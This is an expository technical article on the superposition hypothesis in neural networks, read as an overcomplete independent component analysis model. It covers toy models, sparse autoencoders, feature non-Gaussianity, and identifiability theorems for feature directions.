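# The superposition hypothesis as an independent component analysis model with more sources than dimensions

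## Features, superposition and the question of a unique basis

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer of an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than the layer has numbers, because each property has its own direction in space and the layer adds up the directions of the properties that are present. Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older technique from statistics and signal processing for separating overlapping signals, such as several voices in one recording. Both use the same equation. ICA also has theorems about when only one set of signals could have produced the recordings, and these bear on whether a network has one true set of features.

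### Neurons and directions

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of m numbers, the activation vector h. In many layers, each number is the output of a single unit, or neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

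Researchers therefore look at directions in the m-dimensional activation space as well as at neurons, since a property of the input may correspond to a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for an image network. The activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to something close to the vector for a picture of both. Over ten further examples, the match beat a calibrated baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), whereas adding the raw pixels did not (p ≈ 0.88). Ten is a small sample, but the contrast with the pixels suggests that the additivity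 comes from the network rather than the pictures.

A feature, then, is a property of the input whose strength is a number xᵢ, and its feature direction Wᵢ is the vector that it adds to h per unit of strength. With n features,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ,

or h = Wx for short, where W is the m-by-n matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The features themselves can be as complicated as one likes. Whether a picture contains a dog is a highly nonlinear function of its pixels, and only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, has to be linear.

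None of this settles which properties deserve the name. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with the last, without much attachment to it. Their objection to the first was partly that cat and car seem to be features, while cat+car and cat−car seem to be mixtures of features. Most people will share that intuition, but the equation gives it no support, since

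x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)(W₁ + W₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂)(W₁ − W₂).

The same activation vector can be described as a combination of a cat feature and a car feature, or of a cat+car feature and a cat−car feature. If one description is right and the other wrong, the reason must be how the features' strengths vary from input to input.

### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer has m features or fewer, their directions can all be perpendicular, and a later layer can read any one feature by projecting h onto its direction. With more than m features, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so projecting h onto one feature's direction can also pick up part of other features. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, with interference as a result.

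*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback of superposition with a small example. Three features lie in a plane, with directions of length one at 120° to each other. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The last two should be zero, and the ReLU operation, which is common in neural networks and replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects them. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active at a time and no strength is negative. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, so later layers receive the same input as when no feature is active.

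So the arrangement works better when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. High dimensions also help, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as Elhage and colleagues note. By a lower bound due to Welch, which Shi and colleagues quote, some pair among n directions of length one in m dimensions must overlap by at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but only about 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. The largest overlap in an actual arrangement may be greater than the bound.

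Polysemantic neurons are expected under superposition but do not prove it. For example, a two-neuron layer might represent two features in perpendicular directions, with one feature per neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, and reversing the rotation restores the original code. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions, not neurons.

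### Two microphones, then a third speaker

Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with a room in which two people speak at once and two microphones stand in different places. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on where the speakers and microphones are. Suppose the recordings are h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. Anyone who knows the weights can solve for the voices, and the first is x₁ = (2h₁ − h₂)/3. But ICA has to find both the weights and the voices from the recordings alone.

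This is possible because the voices are assumed to be statistically independent, meaning that the value of one at a given instant carries no information about the value of the other. ICA calls the voices sources and the table of weights the mixing matrix. The model is again h = Wx, with microphones in place of the layer's dimensions and voices in place of features. Klindt and colleagues treat "source" and "feature" as synonyms, along with "factors of variation" and "concepts", which other fields prefer. However, the superposition hypothesis does not include independence, which is a further assumption and may be false.

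If a third person speaks while the number of microphones stays at two, the model becomes overcomplete, meaning that it has more sources than observed dimensions (n greater than m). Even if the weights are known exactly, two equations can't determine three unknowns. For example, if the three columns of W point 120° apart, as in the plane above, adding the same amount to all three voices leaves both recordings unchanged.

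The mixing matrix W can still be identifiable when the voices cannot be recovered, because the voices change at every instant while W stays fixed as long as nobody moves. Suppose the speakers are silent most of the time, and plot each pair of values (h₁, h₂) as a point. Whenever one person speaks alone, the point falls on the line through the origin along that person's column of W. Over time, three streaks appear along the directions of the three columns, although the voices still cannot be separated at moments when everyone talks. Identifying W does not depend on silence. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves a uniqueness theorem for mixing matrices that does not require as many recordings as sources. In a neural network, W contains the feature directions, so whether the features are unique depends on W.

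### What data can and cannot fix

The precise notion is identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of the observed data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coins. The probability that a real coin lands heads is identifiable, since enough tosses reveal it. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports "heads" if the number is zero or more. The settings μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 both give heads about 84% of the time. The reports depend only on the ratio of μ to σ, so no amount of data can distinguish the two settings.

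Every ICA model has two ambiguities of this sort. The first is order, because nothing in the recordings says which speaker is number one. The second is scale: double a column of W, halve the matching source, and the product stays the same. A loud voice far from the microphones is indistinguishable from a quiet voice nearby. Forré writes both at once as

Wx = (WPΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹x),

where P reorders the columns and Λ multiplies each by a non-zero number. The new sources are as independent as the old ones, so no data can rule them out. The number may be negative, unless the model also forbids negative strengths. When Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) separated a pair of mixed signals, the results came out upside down, and they remarked that this had no significance. For features the loss is similarly mild. The line along which a feature direction lies keeps its meaning, and the unit in which one measures the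 feature's strength was arbitrary anyway. "Identifiable" therefore means identifiable up to order and scale.

Gaussian sources bring a much worse ambiguity. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Turn the cloud by 45°, and the new coordinates are

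y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

After the rotation, the cloud looks the same, and y₁ and y₂ are again independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. If Q is the rotation matrix and Qᵀ its inverse, then Wx = (WQᵀ)(Qx), so the mixing matrix WQᵀ accounts for the data exactly as well as W. This is true for any angle of rotation. If cat and car were Gaussian features of equal variance, the data would fit cat+car and cat−car equally well as the features of the layer, and nothing in the data would support the intuition that cat+car and cat−car are mixtures.

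Suppose instead that cat and car are each 1 in the same small share of inputs and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The same rotation now produces coordinates that depend on each other. When y₂ is at its maximum, √2, both cat and car are 1, so y₁ must be 0. When y₂ is 1/√2, exactly one of them is 1, so y₁ cannot be 0. The rotated pair therefore fails as an ICA model of the data, which requires independent sources.

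The correlation between y₁ and y₂ is still zero, so a method that uses only variances and correlations would miss the difference, and Gaussian data contains no further information that could reveal it. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that m observed variables have only about m²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the m² entries of a square mixing matrix. The missing information has to come from aspects of the distribution's shape that the covariances don't capture. A feature that is absent from most inputs has a distribution that is far from Gaussian, so networks are a promising case in this respect.

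### One right set of directions?

Researchers often write that a layer has a feature for some concept. Read literally, this implies that only one set of feature directions is correct for the layer, up to order and scale. Such a set would be a canonical feature basis, although it is not a basis in the strict algebraic sense when n is greater than m. ICA turns the claim into the question of whether only one W with independent sources reproduces the distribution of h, or several do. Klindt and colleagues admit that positing hidden variables that generate the data is somewhat controversial, akin to believing in an ideal Platonic reality. The ICA question assumes less, because it concerns only the activation vectors and the ways of decomposing them.

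The usual tool for finding candidate directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a layer's activation vectors. Its encoder converts h into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h by adding up learned directions weighted by those numbers. Researchers train it to rebuild h accurately with few non-zero entries. Each entry, together with its direction, is called a latent, and researchers treat latents as candidate features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces the idea to Olshausen and Field, who explained the responses of certain cells in the visual system as a sparse code for natural images. Their approach, like later work called dictionary learning, is closely related to ICA. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that its probabilistic form differs from ICA only in having more sources than dimensions and some noise. They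 add that people knew this in the 1990s but seem to have forgotten it.

If the directions are unique, a researcher who finds the direction for "this text is in French" has found something about the layer that anyone else could find again. A complete list of features would even support negative conclusions, such as that the layer has no feature for some property. If several sets of directions fit equally well, the list partly reflects the method that produced it, and a property missing from one list may appear in another. Some uses don't require uniqueness. Shi and colleagues point out that one can read a feature's value accurately from h even when the directions that generated the data are unidentifiable. Someone who only wants to detect French text just needs a reliable detector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating an SAE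 as revealing "the" unique feature basis.

That warning could mean either that no unique set of features exists or that one exists and SAEs fail to find it. Identifiability concerns only the first possibility. It is a property of the model, and it assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution of h, which no finite sample provides. A training method can fail on an identifiable model because it has too little data, settles on a poor solution, or uses an objective that favours something other than the true directions. Shi and colleagues report an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which, for the cases studied, even the optimal SAE recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. So disagreement between two SAEs does not by itself rule out a canonical basis.

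Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the data determine a unique basis either. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returns the same directions every time on Gaussian data whose variances along those directions differ. Yet by the rotation argument, infinitely many mixing matrices fit those data equally well. The method is consistent because it requires the directions to be perpendicular, a constraint that the data do not impose.

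## The toy model of superposition written as an ICA model

Whether a layer's feature directions are unique depends on the distribution of the feature strengths, which nobody knows for a trained language model. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small network on synthetic features. They chose the distribution of the feature strengths, so we can compare their model with ICA part by part.

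### Data, network and loss

Each input to the toy model is a list of n feature strengths, x₁ to xₙ. They stand for the neurons of an imagined larger network in which every feature has a neuron to itself. Each strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The activity rate is p = 1 − S. The network compresses the n strengths into m numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

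h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The second step uses the transpose of W, so the direction that stores a feature also serves to read it. The vector b holds one constant, or bias, per feature. A negative bias removes small amounts of interference, while a positive one lets the network output the average strength of a feature that it doesn't store. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

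where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error in feature i. One experiment had n = 20, m = 5 and Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so that an error in any feature cost 70% as much as the same error in the feature before it.

Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never pays. The loss of the purely linear network behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Storing a feature at full length reduces the first sum, and every overlap between two directions adds to the second. In the experiment above, the linear network gave perpendicular directions to the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The sparsity of the data made no difference to this solution, because the squared error of a linear network depends only on means, variances and correlations.

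With the ReLU and zero bias, overlaps between directions more than 90° apart cause no reconstruction error when only one feature is active, as with the three directions at 120° in the earlier example. With dense features, the ReLU network still behaved like the linear one, but as the features became sparser, it stored more than m of them, often in regular geometric arrangements.

### The parts side by side

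| Toy model | ICA |
|---|---|
| Feature strength xᵢ | Source |
| Feature direction Wᵢ | Column of the mixing matrix |
| Activation vector h | The m recordings |
| More stored features than dimensions | Overcomplete ICA |
| A separate random draw for each feature | Independent sources |
| Strength usually 0, otherwise uniform on [0, 1] | One choice of non-Gaussian source distribution |
| h = Wx with nothing added | ICA without noise |
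| Importance Iᵢ | None |
| Output ReLU(Wᵀh + b) | None in the model of the data; estimating the sources is a separate step |
| Loss L | None; ICA methods have objectives of their own, which use only h |

The three parts without a counterpart all help determine which W training produces. After training they have no effect on h, whose distribution depends only on W and the distribution of x. Importance can still matter indirectly, because if a feature is too unimportant to store, its direction Wᵢ shrinks to zero and no analysis of h could find it. For ICA, then, n should count only the features with non-zero directions. Features with zero directions also affect a formal criterion that Elhage and colleagues give, by which a layer exhibits superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. With two features and one dimension, W = (1, 0) meets this criterion, although the layer ignores the second feature.

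The toy model and ICA also differ in what is known at the start. In the toy model, the experimenter knows x, and training finds a W that lets the network rebuild x. In ICA, only h is known, and the goal is to find W. Elhage and colleagues compare their model at length with compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that uses the same equation when h and W are known and the task is to find a sparse x. So even if a toy network rebuilds x perfectly, it isn't clear that anyone could work out W from h alone.

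Rotating the activation space is easy to confuse with rotating the features. If O is a rotation of the m-dimensional activation space, replacing W with OW leaves the toy network's output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Two training runs can therefore end with different matrices. But this rotation changes h to Oh, so an observer of the activation vectors would see the difference. The ambiguity of Gaussian sources comes from rotating the features, which leaves h unchanged. Identifiability concerns the directions in one trained layer, so only a rotation of the features can prevent it.

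The harmless ambiguities of ICA are fewer in the toy model than usual. Every strength lies between 0 and 1, and anyone who knew this could work out the sign and length of each direction, so only their order would remain ambiguous. Real networks have no such agreed range.

### Independence comes from the sampling

Elhage and colleagues name three assumptions about their data: features are sparse, there are more of them than neurons, and they differ in importance. Independence is not on the list. It enters because each feature gets its own random draw, and their analysis of the loss relies on it. They split the loss according to how many features are active,

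L = SⁿL₀ + pSⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. The weight pᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability that one particular set of k features is active and all the others are not. It is a simple product only because the features switch on and off independently. Elsewhere they do mention independence, as part of the definition of what they call uniform superposition. And to produce correlated features, they changed the recipe so that a single draw switched a whole group on or off.

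Sparsity alone would not make the features independent. Suppose a single draw makes two features both active, with probability p, or both zero, and their non-zero values are drawn separately. The correlation between their values is then 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), which is about 0.75 at p = 0.01 and stays near that value as the features become rarer.

The split also gives the share of inputs on which a feature appears alone. These inputs would form a streak along the feature's direction in a plot of h. As S approaches 1 with n fixed, L₀ and L₁ dominate. With 20 features and p = 0.01, about 98% of inputs have at most one active feature. But Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on 400 features, and at the same activity rate only about 9% of inputs would have at most one active feature. So sparse features can still overlap on most inputs if there are enough of them.

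### How far a feature is from Gaussian

ICA can't separate Gaussian sources, so it matters how far the toy features are from that case. A common measure is excess kurtosis, the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. The fourth cumulant is a combination of averages that is zero for every Gaussian variable. For the toy features one can calculate it exactly. A number drawn uniformly from [0, 1] has an average k-th power of 1/(k + 1), and a feature is non-zero with probability p, so

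E[xᵏ] = p/(k + 1) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The mean is p/2, and the variance is

E[x²] − E[x]² = p/3 − p²/4.

For the fourth cumulant, the general formula gives

κ₄ = E[x⁴] − 4E[x³]E[x] − 3E[x²]² + 12E[x²]E[x]² − 6E[x]⁴

= p/5 − p²/2 − p²/3 + p³ − 3p⁴/8

= p/5 − 5p²/6 + p³ − 3p⁴/8.

At p = 0.1 the fourth cumulant is about 0.0126 and the variance about 0.0308, so the excess kurtosis is about 13. At p = 0.01 the excess kurtosis is about 175. When p is small, the first terms dominate and the ratio is close to (p/5)/(p/3)² = 9/(5p), so halving a feature's frequency roughly doubles its excess kurtosis.

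At the other end, p = 1, the feature is an ordinary uniform variable with excess kurtosis −1.2. The excess kurtosis crosses zero near p = 0.41. The feature is not Gaussian there, since about 59% of its values are exactly 0 and none are negative. Its third cumulant, which measures asymmetry and is also zero for a Gaussian, equals p(1 − p)²/4. Dividing this by the variance to the power 3/2 gives a skewness of about 1.2. An ICA method that used only kurtosis would have no signal for separating the features at this activity rate, but one that also used skewness would.

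A feature can have zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues let active features take values from −1 to 1. These features are symmetric, so their skewness is always zero, and their excess kurtosis is 9/(5p) − 3, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that p, 40% of the values are exactly 0, whereas a Gaussian variable has zero probability of being exactly 0.

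The exact point where the excess kurtosis crosses zero matters little. Elhage and colleagues call their uniform distribution arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural. With exponentially distributed strengths, the excess kurtosis is 6 at p = 1 and about 597 at p = 0.01, with no zero in between. For small p it grows like 1/p under both the uniform and the exponential distribution, so the large values come mainly from the features being rare.

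However, the observer sees h, and each entry of h is a sum over many features. The variances of independent variables add up, and so do their fourth cumulants. So if N features contribute to a neuron with weights of equal size, the neuron's excess kurtosis is that of a single feature divided by N. With 400 features at p = 0.01, the excess kurtosis falls from 175 to about 0.44. Elhage and colleagues mention this effect, without numbers, when they discuss generative models that assume Gaussian hidden variables. The lower kurtosis doesn't affect identifiability, but with a finite sample a small departure from the Gaussian is much harder to measure than a large one.

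### Describing activations and explaining computation

The equation h = Wx can mean that the activation vectors are distributed like Wx for some x with independent entries. It can also mean that the network computes each xᵢ from its input and that later layers use the result. Both are true in the toy model, because the experimenter supplies x and trains the network to return it. In a real network, one can be true without the other.

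Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that a trained network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one. To test whether a network can compute with features in superposition, they trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute value |xᵢ| of each of 100 features. When the features were sparse, it learned to do this approximately, with neurons that each served several features. But its hidden layer was h = ReLU(W₁x), which is not linear in x. For example, if a neuron's input is x₁ − x₂, its output is 1 when only feature 1 is active at full strength, 0 when only feature 2 is, and 0 when both are, whereas adding the two separate outputs would give 1. So a network can compute with features in a layer whose activations don't fit the ICA equation, although the equation still holds for the values just before the ReLU.

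The description can also hold when there is no computation to explain. Multiplying independent sources by a random matrix produces activation vectors that fit h = Wx exactly, even if nothing uses them. Shi and colleagues report a less obvious case, due to Hänni and colleagues (2024). In a suitable random one-layer network, linear readouts can detect whether both features are present, for every pair of yes-or-no features. A researcher who could read such a combination from h might conclude that the network had learned to compute it, even though the weights were random.

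The number of features a network can store also differs from the number it can compute. Shi and colleagues explain that a layer of width m can store a number of yes-or-no features that grows exponentially with m, as long as only a fixed number are active at once. But Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that, for certain families of tasks, a network of fixed depth and numerical precision can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features. This limit applies to a network design that must be able to handle every task in the family, so a network specialised for one task may exceed it.

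A uniqueness theorem for ICA concerns only the description of the activations. Testing whether the network uses a direction requires changing the activation vector along that direction and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Earlier versions of the equation

Researchers have mostly reached this equation through sparse coding. Elhage and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on sparse coding to support their sparsity assumption. They also describe the search for feature directions as a relatively standard sparse coding problem, in which one collects many activation vectors in a table and tries to factor it into a matrix of directions and a table of strengths that are mostly zero. Their survey of related work doesn't discuss ICA, though it covers compressed sensing and disentanglement, which tries to train networks whose individual units match separate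 properties of the data.

Sparse coding has no explicit assumption of independence, but its usual objective is closely related to one. In the form that Klindt and colleagues give, it chooses the strengths that minimise

‖h − Wx‖² + λ Σᵢ|xᵢ|.

The same formula results from a probabilistic model with Gaussian noise and independent strengths, each with a density proportional to exp(−c|xᵢ|). The most probable x given h is the one with the smallest negative log-probability. Since the logarithm turns a product of densities into a sum, each feature contributes a separate penalty. Lewicki and Sejnowski developed a model of this kind around 2000 and treated it as a generalisation of ICA to more sources than recordings. One can still minimise the formula when the features are dependent, but the penalties then serve only to favour small strengths.

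Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used it this way in a 2022 research report from Conjecture, an AI safety company. They generated artificial activation vectors from twice as many random directions as dimensions and trained an SAE with this type of penalty to find the directions. They called the task sparse coding. Their main data deliberately broke the independence assumption by drawing the features' probabilities of being active from a correlated distribution, so certain features tended to appear together. Some features were also much more common than others. They still used uniqueness to choose the size of the SAE. They compared the directions found by SAEs of different sizes, reasoning that a set of directions can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. This reasoning is plausible for artificial data with known directions, but for a real network it assumes that a canonical feature basis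 exists.

ICA had already been applied to language data. Klindt and colleagues list WordICA, which Honkela and colleagues introduced in 2003 to find interpretable components in word vectors. Klindt and colleagues' own account of superposition comes closest to the ICA version, since it uses the vocabulary of sources and draws on identifiability theory to argue that activations are linear in the features. They acknowledge that the theorem behind this argument assumes as many dimensions as features, and they rely on sparsity for the overcomplete case. If at most k of n features are active at once and W is known, compressed sensing can recover the strengths when m exceeds roughly k log(n/k). When W is unknown, sparse coding has to estimate it as well.

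A weaker assumption is enough for some purposes. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, define superposition by the same linear equation with n greater than m, but require only that the features have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with each other. They do treat different inputs as independent draws, which says nothing about whether the features within one input are independent. Their subject is how similar two networks look when both contain the same features in different directions. One standard measure takes the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, and then checks how well these inner products correlate between the two networks. For large samples, Liu and colleagues show that the result is approximately

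tr(G₁G₂)/√(tr(G₁²) tr(G₂²)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the matrices WᵀW of the two networks and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the directions are random and unrelated, this comes to about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would score only about 0.09.

These results don't need independence because they don't depend on which features are the right ones. Replacing the features x with a rotated set Qx in both networks changes G₁ to QG₁Qᵀ and G₂ to QG₂Qᵀ, which leaves every trace in the formula the same. The similarity score is therefore identical whether the shared features are cat and car or cat+car and cat−car, suitably scaled.

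## When the feature directions are unique

If the cat and car features are independent Gaussians with equal variance, then cat+car and cat−car are also independent, and an ICA model fits equally well with either pair. A theorem that Darmois published in 1953 and Skitovich in 1954 implies that this happens only with Gaussian features. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, and x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are also independent of each other, then x₁ and x₂ must both be Gaussian. So if cat and car are rare yes-or-no features, cat+car and cat−car can't replace them in the model.

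This excludes one rival pair in a layer with two features. Establishing a canonical feature basis for a layer in superposition requires excluding many more rivals, because a rival set of directions could point anywhere and contain a different number of features. A more general theorem excludes these rivals too.

### The theorem

Suppose that the activation vectors of a layer follow the model

h = Wx + e

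under these conditions:

- The features x₁ to xₙ are jointly independent, and none of them is constant or Gaussian.
- No feature direction is zero, and no two are collinear.
- The noise e is independent of the features and Gaussian, with any mean and any covariance matrix. It may also be absent.

Suppose a second model h = W′x′ + e′, with n′ features, meets the same conditions and gives h the same distribution. Then n′ = n and W′ = WPΛ, where P reorders the columns of W and Λ multiplies each column by a non-zero number. So the distribution of h determines the number of features and the line each feature direction lies on.

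The conditions don't depend on the number of dimensions m, so two neurons could have a thousand identifiable feature directions. The exception is m = 1, where all directions are collinear. The features don't need finite variances or even finite means, but they must be jointly independent, not just pairwise independent. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips and x₃ is 1 exactly when they differ, each pair is independent, but any two of the three determine the third, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to two features that share a line, because their sum could be treated as a single feature.

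The core of the theorem appears in Kagan, Linnik and Rao's 1973 book *Characterization Problems in Mathematical Statistics*. Forré gives a complete modern proof, restores a constant of proportionality missing from the book's statement, and adds the noise. The ICA community later rediscovered similar results. In 1994 Comon showed that, with equally many sources and recordings, the mixing matrix is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, extended Comon's conditions to a wider class of mixing models and source distributions. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, credit them with the result that, for any number of sources, if none is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns are collinear.

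### Why a rival set of directions cannot fit

The proof works with the characteristic function of h, which is the average

φ(u) = E[exp(i u·h)],

where u is any list of m numbers and i is the imaginary unit. This average always exists, and it determines the distribution of h completely. Leave out the noise for the moment. Then u·h is the sum of the terms xⱼ(Wⱼ·u), and because the features are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Taking logarithms gives

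log φ(u) = ψ₁(W₁·u) + ψ₂(W₂·u) + … + ψₙ(Wₙ·u),

where ψⱼ(t) = log E[exp(i t xⱼ)]. Each feature contributes one function, and that function depends on u only through the single number Wⱼ·u. The formula holds for u near zero, where φ is close to 1. Further out φ may be zero, in which case it has no logarithm.

An example with two neurons and three features contains most of the argument. Let the feature directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let a rival model replace (1, 1) with (1, 2). Write χ₁, χ₂ and χ₃ for the functions that belong to the rival's features. If both models give h the same distribution, then for all small u₁ and u₂

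ψ₁(u₁) + ψ₂(u₂) + ψ₃(u₁ + u₂) = χ₁(u₁) + χ₂(u₂) + χ₃(u₁ + 2u₂).

To isolate χ₃, we shift u by a small vector (0, s) and subtract the original equation from the shifted one. The shift leaves u₁ unchanged, so ψ₁ and χ₁ cancel. We do the same to the resulting equation with a shift (r, 0), which leaves u₂ unchanged and removes what is left of ψ₂ and χ₂. A final shift (q, −q) leaves u₁ + u₂ unchanged and removes ψ₃, so only χ₃ remains. The three shifts change its argument, u₁ + 2u₂, by 2s, r and −q, so the result of taking these three successive differences of χ₃ is zero for all small s, r and q.

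If χ₃ is smooth, dividing by the steps and letting them shrink shows that its third derivative is zero, so near zero χ₃ is a polynomial of degree at most two. For a Gaussian variable with mean μ and variance σ², the corresponding function is iμt − σ²t²/2, and no other kind of variable has a quadratic there. The rival's third feature must therefore be Gaussian, which the conditions forbid.

The general proof tests one direction of the rival in the same way. Each difference removes the term of one other direction in either model. The shift must be perpendicular to the direction being removed but not to the direction under test, which is possible only if the two are not collinear, so the proof needs that condition here. When both models have n features, there are up to 2n − 1 terms to remove, and the surviving function is then a polynomial of degree at most 2n − 2. Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939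 that if a characteristic function is the exponential of a polynomial, the polynomial has degree at most two, which means that the variable is Gaussian or constant. So any rival direction that is not collinear with any original direction belongs to a Gaussian feature.

Forré also proves that the functions are polynomials without assuming that they have derivatives. This proof requires the step size to vary, because sin(2πt) is not a polynomial, but its difference for a step of exactly 1 is always zero.

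It may still seem odd that two neurons can determine three directions or a thousand. Cumulants make this easier to see. The cumulant of order d of the projection u·h is

κ_d(x₁)(W₁·u)ᵈ + … + κ_d(xₙ)(Wₙ·u)ᵈ,

where κ₂ is the variance and κ₄ the fourth cumulant from the earlier calculation. With two neurons, this is a polynomial in u₁ and u₂ with d + 1 coefficients, all of which the distribution of h determines. Three features have six unknowns, namely three angles and three cumulants (fixing the length of each direction at one). The variances and the covariance supply only three numbers, and the fourth cumulants five. The fifth cumulants supply six, and because the fifth powers of any six different directions in a plane are linearly independent, no other three directions could produce the same polynomial, as long as the features' fifth cumulants aren't zero. More features need higher orders.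 These never run out, since a non-Gaussian variable whose moments are all finite has non-zero cumulants of arbitrarily high order.

### Independence instead of sparsity

None of the conditions requires sparsity. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and attributes the uniqueness of the decomposition to independence "rather than sparsity".

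The feature directions can be unique even when the features are not sparse. In the example with three speakers and two microphones, the directions showed up as streaks of points from moments when one person spoke alone. The toy model has no such streaks at p = 1, where every feature is active on every input, with a strength drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. With three features and two neurons, the activation vectors fill a hexagon, and each pair of opposite sides is parallel to one of the feature directions. Anyone who saw enough activation vectors could read the directions off the outline.

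Sparsity guarantees that the features aren't Gaussian, but it doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Features that a single random draw switches on together are dependent however rare they are, and the theorem does not apply to them. Researchers usually support the superposition hypothesis with evidence that features are sparse. For this theorem, that evidence bears only on non-Gaussianity, the easier of the two conditions on the features.

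### Gaussian noise

The noise may have any covariance matrix, so it can be strongly correlated between neurons and stronger in some directions than in others. The proof treats the noise as extra features. Any Gaussian vector in m dimensions is a constant plus a sum of at most m independent Gaussian variables, each multiplying a fixed direction, so a noisy model is a noiseless model with at most m extra Gaussian features. If one of the extra directions is collinear with a real feature direction, the proof adds the Gaussian variable to that feature, which stays non-Gaussian. The argument about differences then applies as before. Any direction of a non-Gaussian feature must also occur in the rival model, again with a non-Gaussian feature, but the directions chosen to represent the noise can differ.

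The same step shows that Gaussian features make only their own directions non-unique. If half the features of a layer were Gaussian, one could move all of them into e, and the directions of the other half would remain unique.

Under the theorem, noise that isn't Gaussian counts as features. If every neuron had its own independent noise, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, these m noise variables would be m features, each with a direction along the axis of one neuron. Very weak features also count separately. Thousands of them can't be treated together as Gaussian noise, even if their sum looks Gaussian, because Cramér proved in 1936 that a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if each of them is. So the number n that the distribution of h determines includes every feature with a non-zero direction, even one whose effect is a billionth of the others', and it could be much larger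 than the number that anyone could find or would care about.

Although the directions are unique, the division between features and noise is not. Forré gives a one-dimensional example in which a feature takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability and the noise is standard Gaussian. An equally valid description has no noise and a continuous feature distributed like the sum of the original feature and noise. No data could distinguish the two descriptions, which give the feature different distributions but the same direction.

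### One Gaussian feature

If two or more features are Gaussian, the rotation argument applies to them, and their directions are not identifiable. Wang and Seigal settled the case of exactly one Gaussian feature. The other n − 1 directions are unique by the theorem above, so only the Gaussian feature's direction is in question. Wang and Seigal call W identifiable if, for every choice of feature distributions with at most one Gaussian, it is unique among the matrices of models with no more features and the same number of Gaussian features.

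Each column Wⱼ of W is a feature direction, and WⱼWⱼᵀ is the m-by-m matrix of products of its entries. W is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are collinear and no weighted sum of W₁W₁ᵀ, …, WₙWₙᵀ, with negative weights allowed, equals bbᵀ for a vector b that is not collinear with any column.

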